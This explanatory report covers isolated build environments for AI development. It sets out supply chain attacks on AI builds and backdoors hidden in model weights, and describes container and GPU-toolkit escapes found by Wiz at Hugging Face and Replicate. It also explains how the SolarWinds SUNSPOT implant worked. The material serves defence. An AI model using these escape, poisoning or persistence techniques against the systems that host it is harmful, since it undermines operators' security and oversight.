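# Isolated build environments for AI systems and the trust they rest on

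## What an isolated build environment is and why AI developers are told to use one

An isolated build environment is a restricted machine, virtual machine or container in which a build runs apart from other work. A build is any automated step that turns code, data or model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) into a file that others will use. Examples include compiling a program, training a model, converting a model to another format and packaging it for release. Isolation limits what the build can access while it runs and what it can leave behind when it ends.

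Software companies adopted such environments because a build runs a lot of code that nobody in the company wrote. Attackers hide malicious code in it to get into finished products, which security specialists call a supply chain attack. AI developers face the same tactic, and they use outside datasets and ready-made models as well as the usual software packages. Government agencies and industry bodies have begun to extend their advice on software builds to AI, though less firmly than one might expect.

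### One small product, from code to release

Suppose a four-person company sells a program that sorts customer emails into complaints, orders and questions. The company downloads an open model from a public sharing site, trains it further on labelled emails, and shrinks it to run on office computers. It then ships the model inside a container image, a single package that holds a program and the system files it needs.

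The developers keep a training script in a code repository, along with a list of the packages it uses. When one of them changes the script, a runner (a machine that executes automated jobs for a repository) installs the packages. The list contains a dozen, but those depend on others, and the total can reach several hundred. Installing a package can execute code that its publisher wrote, so strangers' code may run before the company's own script starts.

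Another job fetches, unpacks and parses a public dataset of emails. The file comes from outside the company, and the library that reads it may have flaws that a crafted file can exploit. The next job loads the downloaded model. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance issued with agencies from seven other countries, describes how an attacker can add malicious code to a saved model so that the code runs when a user loads the file. The training job then runs the company's script on top of outside frameworks and a graphics driver. A conversion tool, also from outside, opens the finished weights and writes a smaller version. The packaging job starts from a base image that someone else maintains. The final job, the upload, brings in little that is new but holds a credential, a secret token that lets its holder publish under the company's name.

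Artifacts are any files that go into these jobs or come out of them, including packages, datasets, weights and images. The machine, virtual machine or container in which a job runs is its build environment. The build platform is the whole service that runs builds. Its usual definition comes from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification that grades how well builds are protected, and covers all the hardware, software, people and organisations that one has to trust for the build to run faithfully.

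SLSA also describes what happens when the company starts a job. The company, as a tenant of the platform, specifies the job and its parameters. The platform's control plane reads these, fetches the initial inputs, prepares a build environment and starts the job inside it. The job then runs its steps, which may include downloading more packages. When it finishes, the control plane writes the provenance, a record of which platform built the artifact, from which source and with which parameters. The tenant controls everything inside the build environment, and SLSA classes the tenant as untrusted. The build steps must therefore be unable to influence the control plane, since they could otherwise falsify the record. To save time, most platforms also keep a build cache of files from earlier builds that later ones reuse.

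### What an attacker wants from a build

Suppose one of those several hundred packages is malicious. Its author may want to steal the customers' emails, the tuned weights or the upload token. The Australian Cyber Security Centre reports that several major AI frameworks and libraries have had critical flaws that could let an attacker steal tokens or run arbitrary code remotely. The author may instead want to alter the artifact by slipping malware into the image or a backdoor into the weights (hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present). Or the author may want to leave something on the machine or in the cache that will affect next week's build as well.

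The attack on the software company SolarWinds combined the last two. As SLSA summarises it, the attacker compromised the build platform and installed an implant that injected malicious behaviour during each build. Other attacks have smaller aims, such as stealing computing time. In 2024, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre, users of a compromised AI library unknowingly installed cryptocurrency miners along with it.

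Isolation works better against some of these aims than others. An attacker can steal little from a build that has no valuable credentials and no way to send data out, and cannot stay on a machine that the platform destroys after each job. But isolation does not stop a malicious package inside a training job from altering the weights that the job is producing. It can only confine the damage to that job's own output.

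This is also why it matters how many jobs share an environment. If the email company runs every job in one environment, a malicious dataset can reach the upload token, and isolating that environment protects only the systems outside it. Giving each job its own environment keeps the token out of reach of the code that parses the dataset.

### The argument for isolation

The argument for isolating builds rests on three premises: nobody can review every input to a build, some inputs will eventually be hostile, and the harm a hostile input does depends largely on what the build can access. If these premises hold, developers do better to limit what every build can access than to rely entirely on recognising hostile inputs in advance.

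The first premise is the easiest to defend. In *S3C2 Summit 2025-07*, their account of a closed meeting of US government practitioners, Hamer, Morrison and colleagues (2026) record one participant's impression that nobody is really reviewing open-source code, despite the saying that many eyes make bugs shallow. Even willing reviewers would struggle, because industry practitioners cited by Rahman, Acar and colleagues (2026) in *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* say a harmful change can look like an honest mistake. Models are harder still to review. Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024) warn in *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* that some are too complex to inspect thoroughly and might execute arbitrary code without anyone detecting it.

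On hostile inputs, the Australian Cyber Security Centre cites research from 2025 in which malicious model files kept appearing on popular sharing platforms, undetected by the platforms' security checks. Even if malicious files are rare, a small team's risk adds up as it installs and updates packages. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose one package version in 10,000 is malicious and the email company installs 300 packages. The chance that at least one is malicious is 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰, or about 3 per cent. If every package then gets a new version each month, the company takes in 3,600 versions in a year, and the chance rises to about 30 per cent. This calculation assumes the risks are independent, whereas real risks cluster around popular or neglected packages, but exposure does grow with each update.

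The third premise needs more care. A build has to reach at least its own inputs and output, so isolation can reduce harm but can't eliminate it. Isolation also shifts trust more than it removes it. A company that can rely less on the trustworthiness of several hundred publishers now has to trust whoever runs the build platform. SLSA's guiding principles treat a trusted computing base, meaning everything that must behave correctly for a security claim to hold, as unavoidable. They recommend keeping it small by trusting a few platforms that experts harden by hand instead of thousands of developers with permission to upload packages. This helps as long as the platform is better defended than the average publisher, but the SolarWinds attack showed that it may not be.

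Screening is still useful, because a scanner removes known malware with little effort. But the practitioners whom Rahman and colleagues recorded described one form of confinement, cutting a build off from the outside network once it has downloaded its packages, as more reliable than depending on reputation scores or policies alone. Ten people's judgement is thin evidence, but the reasoning is clear, since a closed network connection doesn't depend on judging each package correctly, as a reputation score does.

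### How AI builds differ from ordinary ones

Opinions vary on how much AI builds differ from other software builds. Anton Chuvakin, a security adviser at Google, thinks AI development is similar enough to ordinary software development for existing measures to adapt readily, though his *Same same but also different* (2025) lists differences in how the two handle data, inspection and provenance. Some of the government practitioners went further, telling Hamer and colleagues that anyone who analyses systems built on language models "as AI" rather than as software misses most of the problem. They have a point, because attacks that use mistyped package names or stolen passwords work on AI companies as they do on everyone else. The differences are mostly of degree, but several directly affect isolation.

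AI projects depend on many libraries and tools, and each one adds code that may be flawed or malicious. They also use files that blur the line between code and data, which Booth and colleagues identify as a challenge specific to AI. A saved model may contain code by design, whereas an ordinary build can treat an image or a table of figures as inert, as long as the program that reads it is sound. The Australian Cyber Security Centre adds that attackers can hide malware in segments within a model's weights or metadata, where antivirus software may not scan. The malware then reassembles itself when someone loads or runs the model, while the model still performs as expected.

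Training usually needs GPUs, the processors that do the heavy arithmetic, and a build that uses a GPU must be able to communicate with it. GPU drivers and firmware add ways to attack a system, so a confined build with a GPU attached is less well isolated than one without.

Training a model is also expensive to repeat. An engineer who distrusts a compiled program can delete it and compile it again in minutes, but a large training run can occupy many GPUs for weeks. Booth and colleagues advise that any response to a vulnerability take into account the time and expense of rebuilding a model, and Chuvakin names the length and cost of training as an obstacle to applying SLSA to AI. Training teams are therefore under pressure to keep machines running between experiments, resume from saved states and reuse processed data, and each of these habits gives an intruder a way to persist from one run to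 the next.

The last difference is in how people work. Chuvakin describes AI training as often a series of improvised steps that no central configuration records. Much of this work happens in notebooks, which are interactive documents that let a data scientist run fragments of code one at a time and in any order, sometimes on a laptop that also holds saved passwords and private keys. Such a session is hardly a build, because nobody defined it in advance and nobody could repeat it from the record, but its output can still end up in a product. This may be the email company's biggest gap, because it can confine its automated jobs perfectly and still ship a model that someone tuned by hand.

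### What official guidance recommends, and how strongly

The October 2025 guidance, updated in March 2026, advises organisations to store and test outside data on dedicated isolated systems and to move it inward only after it has passed. This is the closest it comes to discussing isolated build environments, and it does not give the same advice for builds. For software, it recommends checking signatures, scanning for malware and granting programs only the permissions they need. For hardware, it recommends signed drivers, verified start-up and a properly segmented network. For wider advice on development, it refers readers to *Guidelines for secure AI system development* from the UK National Cyber Security Centre, which also put its name to the 2025 guidance.

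Quarantining data and isolating builds are easy to confuse because both involve a separate machine. A quarantine holds a file until it passes testing. An isolated build confines the work itself, even when its inputs have passed every test. If the email company's scanner misses a malicious file, the quarantine lets it through, and only the build's isolation can limit the harm. But a well-isolated training job will still learn from poisoned data without raising an alarm, so neither measure can replace the other.

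The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) comes closer to recommending isolated builds specifically. Its Secure Software Development Framework lists practices for any organisation that writes software, and a 2024 document by Booth and colleagues adapts that list to AI. One task is to "separate and protect each environment involved in software development", which in the adapted list includes the model training environment. The task has high priority, meaning it is critically important compared with other tasks. However, the document distinguishes recommendations, which organisations should follow, from considerations, which they should think about following. Separating execution environments, by isolation or other means, is only a consideration, to be done "to the extent feasible". Giving training pipelines the fewest permissions they need and monitoring them continuously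 are both recommendations. Checking training data for signs of poisoning and scanning acquired models are separate tasks, both of high priority.

*Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), a draft revision of the general framework, gives more concrete examples of how to carry out the same task. NIST opened the draft for comment in December 2025. An organisation might divide its network so that environments are isolated from one another and from the live product, and so that components within each environment are isolated too. It might also limit internet access to what is strictly necessary and keep people from logging in directly to systems such as build services. The draft states that none of its examples is compulsory. In May 2026, NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF* page still listed version 1.1 as final.

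The official position is therefore that developers should separate their environments but can choose how. NIST leaves the method open because it writes for organisations of every size and deliberately specifies outcomes rather than techniques, not because it doubts the value of isolation. Both of its documents also warn against using them as checklists. But neither document explains what conditions an environment must meet to be meaningfully isolated.

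### SLSA's levels and its five guarantees

SLSA addresses that question in some detail. Like the guidance above, it is voluntary, but a platform that claims one of its levels must meet specific requirements. The current version, 1.2, grades builds as follows, with Level 0 meaning no guarantees.

| Build level | What has to happen | Main protection | Effort needed to forge the record |
|---|---|---|---|
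| 1 | The platform automatically generates provenance, which may be incomplete and unsigned | Against mistakes | Trivial |
| 2 | The build runs on a hosted platform, not on someone's own workstation, and the platform generates and signs the provenance | Against tampering after the build | A deliberate attack, though perhaps an easy one |
| 3 | The platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing key away from the build steps | Against tampering during the build | Exploiting a flaw beyond the ability of most attackers |

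Isolation in the strict sense thus enters only at Level 3. A team can reach Level 2 by moving its jobs from a laptop to a hosted service, and gain a signed record, while its builds can still interfere with one another. At Level 3 the platform must guarantee five things, and must do so even between two builds of the same project:

- A build cannot get at the platform's own secrets, such as the key that signs provenance. A malicious package in the email company's training job could then not sign a false account of where the weights came from.
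- Two builds that run at the same time cannot influence each other, for instance by altering the memory of another process on the same machine.
- A build cannot persist in, or influence, the environment of a later one. The platform must therefore provide an ephemeral environment, created fresh for one build and destroyed afterwards.
- A build cannot plant false entries in a cache that another build uses. The output has to be identical whether or not the cache is in use, a test that is awkward to apply to training, where results often differ slightly from run to run anyway.
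- The platform opens no service through which someone could influence a build remotely, unless the provenance records every such interaction among the build's parameters.

Of the attacker's three aims, the list best counters staying in place, which the rules on fresh environments and caches both address. It also stops one build from altering another's artifact. It protects less against theft than a quick reading suggests. The rule about secrets covers the platform's secrets but not the tokens the email company gives its own jobs, and no rule prevents a malicious package from sending the customers' emails to a server abroad.

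That last gap is the difference between an isolated build and a hermetic one. A hermetic build can use only inputs that someone declared and fixed in advance, which SLSA glosses as running with roughly no network access. An isolated build at Level 3 may download whatever it likes halfway through. SLSA's maintainers left hermeticity out because it would demand substantial changes to the platform and to every single build, and they list it among possible additions for a future Level 4. (The word has a second shade of meaning. Hamer and colleagues take their definition from the build tool Bazel, where the point is that identical inputs always give identical output.)

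SLSA's scope creates two further limits. Level 3 ensures that a well-intentioned build runs securely, but it does not stop a producer from doing something reckless. For example, a build can pass work to a machine outside the platform's protection and still satisfy the isolation requirement. A level also covers only the build itself and not its dependencies, so the email company could earn Level 3 for a product made entirely from packages with no level. The maintainers defend this as the only workable approach, because if levels covered dependencies, producers would have to wait for everyone earlier in the supply chain to qualify first.

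### What practitioners find hard

It is hard to tell from outside how this works in practice, because few companies describe their build systems in public. The best recent accounts come from two day-long meetings held in 2025 by the Secure Software Supply Chain Center (S3C2), a group of researchers at several US universities. Twelve people from six US government agencies attended the July meeting, and ten practitioners from eight companies attended the September one. Both groups spoke on condition that nobody would attribute remarks to them. Because the groups were small and the organisers chose people interested in the subject, the meetings show what difficulties exist but not how common they are.

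Some of the government participants told Hamer and colleagues that they had succeeded in isolating builds, and one noted that hermetic builds were becoming more common. Others had difficulty because their staff need to reach development systems remotely, and a rule strict enough to keep out a foreign intelligence service may also keep out a colleague working away from the office. The participants wanted a way to tell the two apart, and mentioned "zero trust" designs, which check every request regardless of where it comes from, only as a possible solution.

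The company practitioners disagreed about where builds should run. Some considered cloud-hosted runners safer because they are better isolated and consistently maintained. Others preferred to operate their own runners, which they could control and inspect. Rahman and colleagues present this as a long-running debate, and it probably has no general answer, since both options have real advantages. Participants also raised a newer worry that they cannot always find out how often GitHub, the largest host of code repositories, updates the system images on its hosted runners, or which tools those images contain. Some now treat the image as another outside dependency that needs review.

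Many in the same group were also unsure how to interpret SLSA's levels or fit their internal systems to them, even though they specialised in this area and SLSA's first drafts were four years old. They worried that they often could not establish which job had run a build, and a record of the build's origin means little without that information. They discussed the idea of extending such records to AI by issuing a signed statement for each training step, but did not have this in operation. They had also begun to count developers' own machines, including their editors and plug-ins, as part of the supply chain, and were considering replacing them with temporary development environments in the cloud.

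Participants discussed people as often as machines. Those from government doubted whether the data scientists who develop many AI systems had received any security training. Participants also could not agree on what kind of problem they were facing. Hamer and colleagues list six possible diagnoses for build infrastructure: nobody yet knows what they want; needs vary too much from place to place for a general solution; the tools do not exist; the tools exist but are unusable; the tools are usable but nobody can demonstrate this to those who would pay; or the field is working on the wrong problem and will end up handing its trust to a single company. The participants thought there was evidence for all six.

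## How containers, virtual machines and GPU access separate a build from its host

SLSA Level 3 requires a platform to keep builds isolated from one another but lets the platform's operator choose how. Most platforms use containers, small virtual machines or something between the two. All of these limit how a build can use the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the machine's memory, disks, network and devices.

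A program can do arithmetic by itself, but to open a file, send data or start another program it must make a system call, which hands the task to the kernel. The kernel has full control of the machine, so an attacker who can misdirect it has that control too. Isolation methods differ in which code receives the build's system calls and in how much an attacker gains from a flaw in that code.

### Containers share the host's kernel

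A container is a group of ordinary processes on the host, and the kernel limits what they can see and do. When the email company's job that parses the public dataset opens a file, Linux checks the permissions of the user account the job runs under. The administrator account, root, bypasses most of these checks, and containers often run as root unless someone configures them otherwise. Linux therefore splits root's powers into separate capabilities, such as permission to reconfigure the network, and a container normally gets only some of them.

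Namespaces give the job its own list of processes, file system and network connections, with no way to refer to the host's. A user namespace maps root inside the container to an account without special rights outside it. Resource limits, which Linux calls cgroups, cap memory and processor time. They stop a runaway parser from starving other jobs but don't hide anything from it. A filter called seccomp blocks system calls that the job doesn't need, before the kernel acts on them. Many hosts add AppArmor or SELinux, which restrict the files a program may use.

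*Goldilocks Isolation* (Moore and Zenla, 2025) recounts how developers added these layers over the years, starting with namespaces alone. A job in a container still makes its permitted calls directly to the kernel that serves the host and every other container on it. A flaw in the kernel code that handles any of those calls can give an attacker control of the whole machine.

Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), which researchers disclosed on 29 April 2026, was a flaw in the Linux kernel's cryptography code that let a program without special rights alter the kernel's cached copy of any file it could read. Im (2026), in *Copy Fail*, describes how an attacker inside a container could use it to gain root on the host. According to Docker, the flaw affected kernels going back to about 2017, and most Linux distributions had no fix ready on the day it was disclosed.

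CircleCI, a company that runs builds for other firms, responded to the flaw differently depending on how it isolated each job. Some jobs run in Docker containers on shared machines, where the kernel separates one customer from another. For these, the company blocked the faulty component across its fleet the same day. Other jobs each get a virtual machine, which CircleCI destroys when the job ends. Customers already have root inside it, so the flaw gave them no new privileges, and the company could wait for patched system images.

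### The runc flaws of November 2025

The kernel is only part of a container's boundary. A program called a container runtime needs high privileges to set up the namespaces and filters before the job starts. The usual runtime is runc, which Docker, Podman and Kubernetes (which runs containers across many machines) use by default.

In November 2025 runc's maintainers disclosed three flaws that let a container take over its host. Linux exposes many kernel settings as files in the /proc directory, and runc protects the dangerous ones by covering them with harmless files. Sarai (2025), in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*, traces two of the flaws to insufficient checks on the files runc was putting in place. An attacker who replaced one of those files during set-up could gain write access to a setting runc was supposed to protect. The third flaw let an attacker redirect data runc was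 writing, and also defeated AppArmor and SELinux. The maintainers had known this kind of attack was possible and were still working on a thorough defence when the reports arrived.

All three attacks require control over how a container attaches its files. A Dockerfile, the set of instructions from which Docker builds an image, can specify this, so a malicious one could attack a machine that only builds the image. The email company's packaging job would have been exposed if it had built an image from a stranger's Dockerfile.

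The maintainers fixed the flaws in runc 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3, with more than 20 patches. Sarai also recommends user namespaces and running the job as an ordinary user to guard against the first two flaws, and running runc itself without root privileges to guard against the third. CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities a technical overview* (2025) rates the practical risk as much lower for organisations that run only vetted images. That is fair, but it doesn't much help a team that isolates builds because it can't vet everything. The maintainers of LXC, another container system, regard any container without a user namespace as fundamentally insecure and don't count escapes from such containers as security bugs.

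### gVisor puts a second kernel in between

gVisor, a sandbox developed at Google, keeps the format of a container but stops the build from calling the host's kernel directly. gVisor's *Security Model* describes two main parts. The Sentry is an ordinary program that intercepts the build's system calls and carries them out with its own code, in effect a second kernel. The Gofer is a separate process that manages the container's files. When the parsing job reads the dataset, the Sentry handles the call and, if it needs data from the host, makes a read of its own without passing on the job's arguments.

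The Sentry is written in Go, which prevents many of the memory errors common in C, the language of the Linux kernel. It implements only widely used features, and it can't create network sockets on the host unless the operator turns on host networking. A build therefore shouldn't be able to reach a flaw in an obscure part of the host's kernel. The directfs setting determines whether the Sentry can open files itself or must ask the Gofer for them. Namespaces and a strict seccomp filter still confine an attacker who exploits a flaw in the Sentry, so an escape usually requires a second flaw.

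Opinions differ on whether gVisor isolates a build as strongly as a virtual machine does. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation*, a 2025 paper on filtering system calls, ranks gVisor lower because it relies on the host's operating system. gVisor's developers answer that virtual machines rely on host code too. They argue that the code that imitates hardware devices can be more complicated than a simple system call and often runs without a sandbox of its own. This argument applies well to a large virtual machine with dozens of imitated devices, but much less to one with only a few.

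### MicroVMs give each build its own kernel

A microVM is a virtual machine pared down in this way. It runs its own complete Linux kernel, the guest kernel, which receives all of the build's system calls. A hypervisor uses the processor's virtualisation features to keep the guest out of the host's memory. On Linux hosts the hypervisor is usually KVM, which is part of the host's kernel. Another program, the virtual machine monitor, starts the guest and imitates the few devices it needs, such as a disk and a network card. Amazon uses one such monitor, Firecracker, to run customers' code in its Lambda and Fargate services, as Prasakis (2026) notes in *SideKernel*. Kata Containers packages the same approach so that ordinary container tools can use it.

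If a malicious package exploits a flaw like Copy Fail here, it gains root in a guest that holds one build. To reach beyond the guest, it needs a flaw in the monitor, KVM or the processor. A flaw in the monitor gives it the monitor's rights on the host, which a careful operator limits, while a flaw in KVM can give it control of the host.

Moore and Zenla object that KVM is part of Linux, so the whole host kernel remains in the trusted computing base. They cite attacks in which a guest got the host kernel to do work for it. Both work for Edera, which sells a product built on a different hypervisor, but they're right that the host kernel still matters, although a guest reaches it through a much narrower interface than a container does.

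Virtual machines have serious flaws. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) report that, according to public records, every major sandboxing and virtualisation product they checked had a critical flaw within two years. They recommend combining dissimilar mechanisms so that no single flaw would compromise the whole system.

### What the stronger boundaries cost

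Moore and Zenla also timed the alternatives on one physical server with an eight-core Intel processor and 16 GB of memory. Each system had four virtual processors and 4 GB of memory for these tests. The figures are averages of five runs, and the start-up times include everything up to a running container except the image download.

| System | Start-up time | Calculation speed (events per second) |
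|---|---|---|
| Docker with runc | 0.57 s | 368 |
| gVisor | 0.68 s | 367 |
| Kata Containers | 1.91 s | 367 |
| Firecracker | 2.42 s | 184 |

gVisor and Kata barely slow calculation. Firecracker probably scored low because the container software paired with it made poor use of the four processors. Small differences in start-up time mean little, because Docker's own time fell from 0.57 to 0.38 seconds when the same server ran under Edera's hypervisor.

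Work that makes many system calls slows down more. Compiling the Linux kernel with eight processors and 16 GB of memory took 5 per cent longer on Edera's product than on Docker. The authors report that Edera's product was 59 per cent faster than gVisor and 52 per cent faster than Kata. Depending on what "faster" means here, gVisor took between 1.7 and 2.6 times as long as Docker, and Kata between 1.6 and 2.2 times. Firecracker couldn't run this test in their set-up.

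For the email company, installing several hundred packages resembles the compilation because both involve many small files and short-lived processes, while training is mostly calculation. A two-second start-up delay is negligible in an hour-long training job, but it would annoy a developer who runs a ten-second test repeatedly all day.

Virtual machines also use more memory than containers because each one holds its own guest kernel and that kernel's services. *Docker Containers vs. Virtual Machines*, a 2026 comparison, adds that caching and memory limits affect the result, so a fair test has to hold them constant along with the hardware. The extra memory matters when a platform packs many tiny jobs onto one host, but hardly matters when a single training job fills the machine.

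A virtual machine can shield a build from other jobs on the same host. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) reports an 80-minute test in which one job ran while up to seven others put pressure on the host's memory. Performance fell under both runc and gVisor as more jobs joined, because all of them competed for the same locks in the host's kernel. A Firecracker guest was slower just after start-up, while it acquired its memory, but after that the other jobs had no effect on it.

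### Why GPUs weaken the boundary

A build that uses a GPU must send commands to the GPU's driver, a large piece of software that runs inside a kernel. In a container, that kernel is the host's. gVisor's developers avoid passing specialised device commands through to the host, but a build can't use a GPU without them, so any GPU support exposes the host's driver to the build again.

A virtual machine can run its own GPU driver if the host gives it the entire GPU, an arrangement called passthrough. The GPU can then read and write the guest's memory without going through the processor. A hardware unit called an IOMMU translates the addresses the GPU uses and keeps it out of memory belonging to the host or other guests. The boundary between the guest and the rest of the machine then depends on the IOMMU and the GPU as well as the hypervisor.

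The experiments in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) needed GPU passthrough, which the paper says weakens the isolation boundary. This need was also one reason the experimenters could not use a minimal virtual machine monitor. The paper adds that cloud providers avoid passthrough for untrusted work, but that can't be a general rule, because *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes passthrough as typical even for virtual machines whose memory the hardware encrypts. The 2025 paper also counts the GPU and its connections as additional targets for attack.

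Sharing one GPU among several users is riskier. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature divides a card into slices, and a platform can give each container a slice. But *PAGE404* (2026) points out that the containers still share one driver in the host's kernel, and presents an attack on this arrangement that needs no administrator rights. The attack works through page migration, in which hardware helps move blocks of memory between the processor and the GPU. NVIDIA also offers virtual GPUs that give each user a separate driver, but not on machines with ARM processors.

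### The helper that connects containers to GPUs

Containers that use an NVIDIA GPU need libraries that match the host's driver. Another privileged program, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, supplies these libraries by running helper programs on the host each time a container starts.

In May 2025 researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, reported a flaw in one of these helpers. The flaw, CVE-2025-23266, scored 9.0 out of 10 for severity. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that the helper ran as root but inherited environment variables from the container image. These variables are named settings that affect how a program behaves, so whoever wrote the image could make the trusted helper run their code on the host. Because that code ran outside the container from the start, seccomp and namespaces could not contain it.

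NVIDIA published its advisory in July and fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8. Operators who couldn't upgrade immediately could disable the helper. Wiz advised operators to start with machines that run public or untrusted images, even if those machines aren't exposed to the internet, because the image itself contains the attack.

It was the second critical flaw Wiz had found in the toolkit. The first, CVE-2024-0132, arose because the toolkit checked a set of file paths some time before using them, so an attacker could change where they led in between. NVIDIA fixed it in version 1.16.2. In July 2026 the company disclosed another flaw of this type, CVE-2026-24260, with a severity score of 8.5 according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026). It affected every version up to 1.19.0, and Red Hat ships the corrected 1.19.1. More flaws are likely because the helper still has to work as root on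 files that a stranger supplied.

Platforms can limit the damage from a container escape by running both the container and the toolkit inside a virtual machine with its own GPU. An attacker who escapes from the container is then in the virtual machine rather than on the host.

### How Wiz crossed from one customer to many in 2024

Before finding the toolkit flaws, Wiz's researchers had tested two companies that run AI models for the public. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, let users upload a model and try it on the company's machines. The researchers uploaded a doctored copy of the language model GPT-2, in a format that can contain code, and gained control of the container that served it.

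Wiz reported that the researchers could go further without a kernel flaw because the container could reach a cloud service that gives each machine its own credentials. They could use the host's credentials to act as the host within the cluster, the group of machines that Kubernetes manages, and read secrets stored there. Wiz called the setting that allowed this a common insecure default and recommended blocking containers from the credential service.

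They then turned to Spaces, where Hugging Face hosts users' applications. The environment that ran the applications was quite restrictive, so they moved their code into the build step. From there they could reach an internal registry that stored container images for many customers, and they could read and overwrite all of the images. An attacker could have replaced other people's applications without escaping from the build environment.

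Hugging Face said it had resolved all the issues and strengthened the separation around the areas where models run. It had also brought in Wiz's tools to watch for vulnerabilities and unsafe settings. It kept accepting the risky model format, with scans and warnings, because so many users relied on it. In July 2026, however, Hugging Face disclosed that an intruder had again got from a single data-processing job to a host and then to cluster credentials.

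Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* describes an attack on Replicate, which also runs customers' models, in which the researchers did not escape their container. They could not easily reach the host and had no credentials for the cluster, but their container shared a network namespace with a trusted program that passed requests to and from the model. The container also had the capabilities needed to capture and forge network traffic, and the trusted program's connection was unencrypted. The researchers inserted commands into that connection and reached a queue that held many customers' requests. Using a second account of their own, they showed that they could read a request and change the answer.

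Replicate's engineers nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke explain the cause in *Shared network vulnerability disclosure*. They knew that internal traffic needed encryption but thought network isolation gave them time to add it, and they missed that the two containers shared a network. They removed the two network capabilities within 24 hours of consulting Wiz and had encrypted all internal traffic from model containers by 20 February 2024. They found no sign that anyone else had used the flaw.

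Wiz later used the toolkit flaw CVE-2024-0132 to get through the container boundary as well. Ben-Sasson and Riancho (2025), in *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage*, describe using it to reach a host at Replicate, where they found the password to the central queue. At DigitalOcean, they used the same flaw to obtain credentials for a cluster of 727 machines. Replicate's earlier repairs had closed the route through the network but could not protect a password on a host that an attacker controlled.

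### Choosing a boundary for each build

MicroVMs suit jobs that handle unchecked code or files and need no GPU. At the email company, these are package installation, dataset parsing and model conversion. The cloud is often the obstacle, because a rented machine is usually a virtual machine already and may not allow others inside it. Moore and Zenla report that an entire physical server at Amazon costs more than 4 dollars an hour, compared with less than a cent for the smallest virtual one. A small company can instead rent a fresh virtual machine for each job, or use gVisor for programs that run acceptably under it.

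Packaging needs care because container builds start containers of their own. Running the image-building tool without root privileges, inside a virtual machine used only for this job, protects against flaws in both runc and the kernel. For training, the company's best option is an entire GPU attached to a virtual machine that no one else uses. A slice of a shared card may be cheaper, but it leaves the customers' emails and the new weights protected by a driver that strangers can also attack.

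Plain containers are still reasonable for code the company wrote itself, on machines where every job belongs to the same team and has access to the same secrets. They also keep builds tidy and repeatable, which is why most teams adopted them. Wiz advises assuming that any container has a flaw and putting at least one stronger barrier, such as virtualisation, around it.

A supplier that says a build "runs in a container" tells its customers very little. The phrase could describe an unprivileged job alone on its own machine or a root job that shares a kernel, a GPU driver and an image registry with strangers. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) make a similar complaint in *AI Sandboxes* about the word "sandbox", which covers such different boundaries that a reviewer can judge little from the name alone. A customer needs to know whose jobs share the kernel, whether the build runs as root, which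 privileged helpers act on its files, whether it has a GPU, and what it can reach over the network.

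## Starting each build clean: leftover state, shared runners and caches

Containers and virtual machines separate builds that run at the same time. They are less effective at separating builds that run one after another, because the second may start on a machine the first altered or load files the first stored. A hostile build can then affect a later release without escaping its own environment.

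### What a build can leave behind

Suppose the email company keeps one runner on all week and sends every job to it. On Monday a malicious package runs during an installation job. It can start a background process that keeps running after the job ends, and on Tuesday that process can copy the upload token while the release job is using it. The package can also replace a tool that later jobs rely on, such as the Python interpreter. It may even be enough for the package to change a setting so that the package installer fetches files from the attacker's server.

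Many teams clean up between jobs by deleting the working folder. This removes accidental leftovers but not deliberate ones, since code with root access can alter any file on the machine, including the clean-up script. Nobody can list every place an attacker might have hidden something, so discarding the machine is safer.

### From image to destruction

An ephemeral environment starts from an image, here a stored copy of a disk with an operating system and common tools. For each job, the control plane creates a new machine from the image and issues any credentials the job needs. When the build steps finish, the platform copies out the artifact and the logs, then destroys the machine, including its disk and memory.

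Nothing else should carry over, whether a running process, a changed tool, a temporary file or an open connection. Credentials need separate handling, because destroying a machine does not cancel a token that an attacker has already copied from it. GPUs also need it, because they outlast the virtual machines that use them. The platform has to reset the card and clear its memory before the next job gets it.

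Suppliers don't always mean the same thing by "ephemeral". Some create a new container for each job but keep the host for months, so a job that escapes its container can leave something behind. Others start machines in advance to save time, which is harmless as long as no job has run on them. An environment isn't fresh if the platform starts it from a snapshot taken after an earlier job.

A fresh machine can also start out compromised if its image is. Khan (2023), in *One Supply Chain Attack to Rule Them All*, describes a misconfiguration that gave access to GitHub's internal infrastructure and secrets. Khan thought it very likely that an attacker could have used this access to put malicious code into all the base images for GitHub's hosted runners. Every customer's new machine would then have started with that code on it. GitHub paid Khan $20,000 for the report.

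Projects that make their own images can at least keep published ones from changing. PyTorch, a widely used framework for training models, prepares images with its dependencies already installed. According to PyTorch's *Document CI/CD security philosophy*, the project has configured its image registry so that a malicious code change cannot alter the image stored under an existing name.

### The implant on SolarWinds' build server

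The SolarWinds attack is the best-known case of an intruder exploiting a long-lived build server. According to Krebs on Security (2021), SolarWinds found that the attackers first entered its development environment on 4 September 2019. They soon began testing ways to insert hidden code into Orion, the company's network management software. The tool they used to insert the code, which investigators call SUNSPOT, has a build date of 20 February 2020, more than five months after they first got in.

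*SUNSPOT*, an analysis by CrowdStrike, one of the security firms that helped to investigate, explains how the tool worked. A scheduled task started it whenever the server booted. Once a second, the tool checked whether Microsoft's build program was running and, if so, read the program's memory to find out whether it was building Orion. If it was, the tool compared one source file with an expected fingerprint, a short value computed from the file's contents. Replacing a mismatched file could have broken the build, and the developers would probably have investigated. If the file matched, the tool swapped it for a version containing the backdoor, waited for the build to finish and restored the original.

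The swap took place on the build server and lasted only as long as the build, so reviewers reading the source code in the repository would have found nothing wrong.

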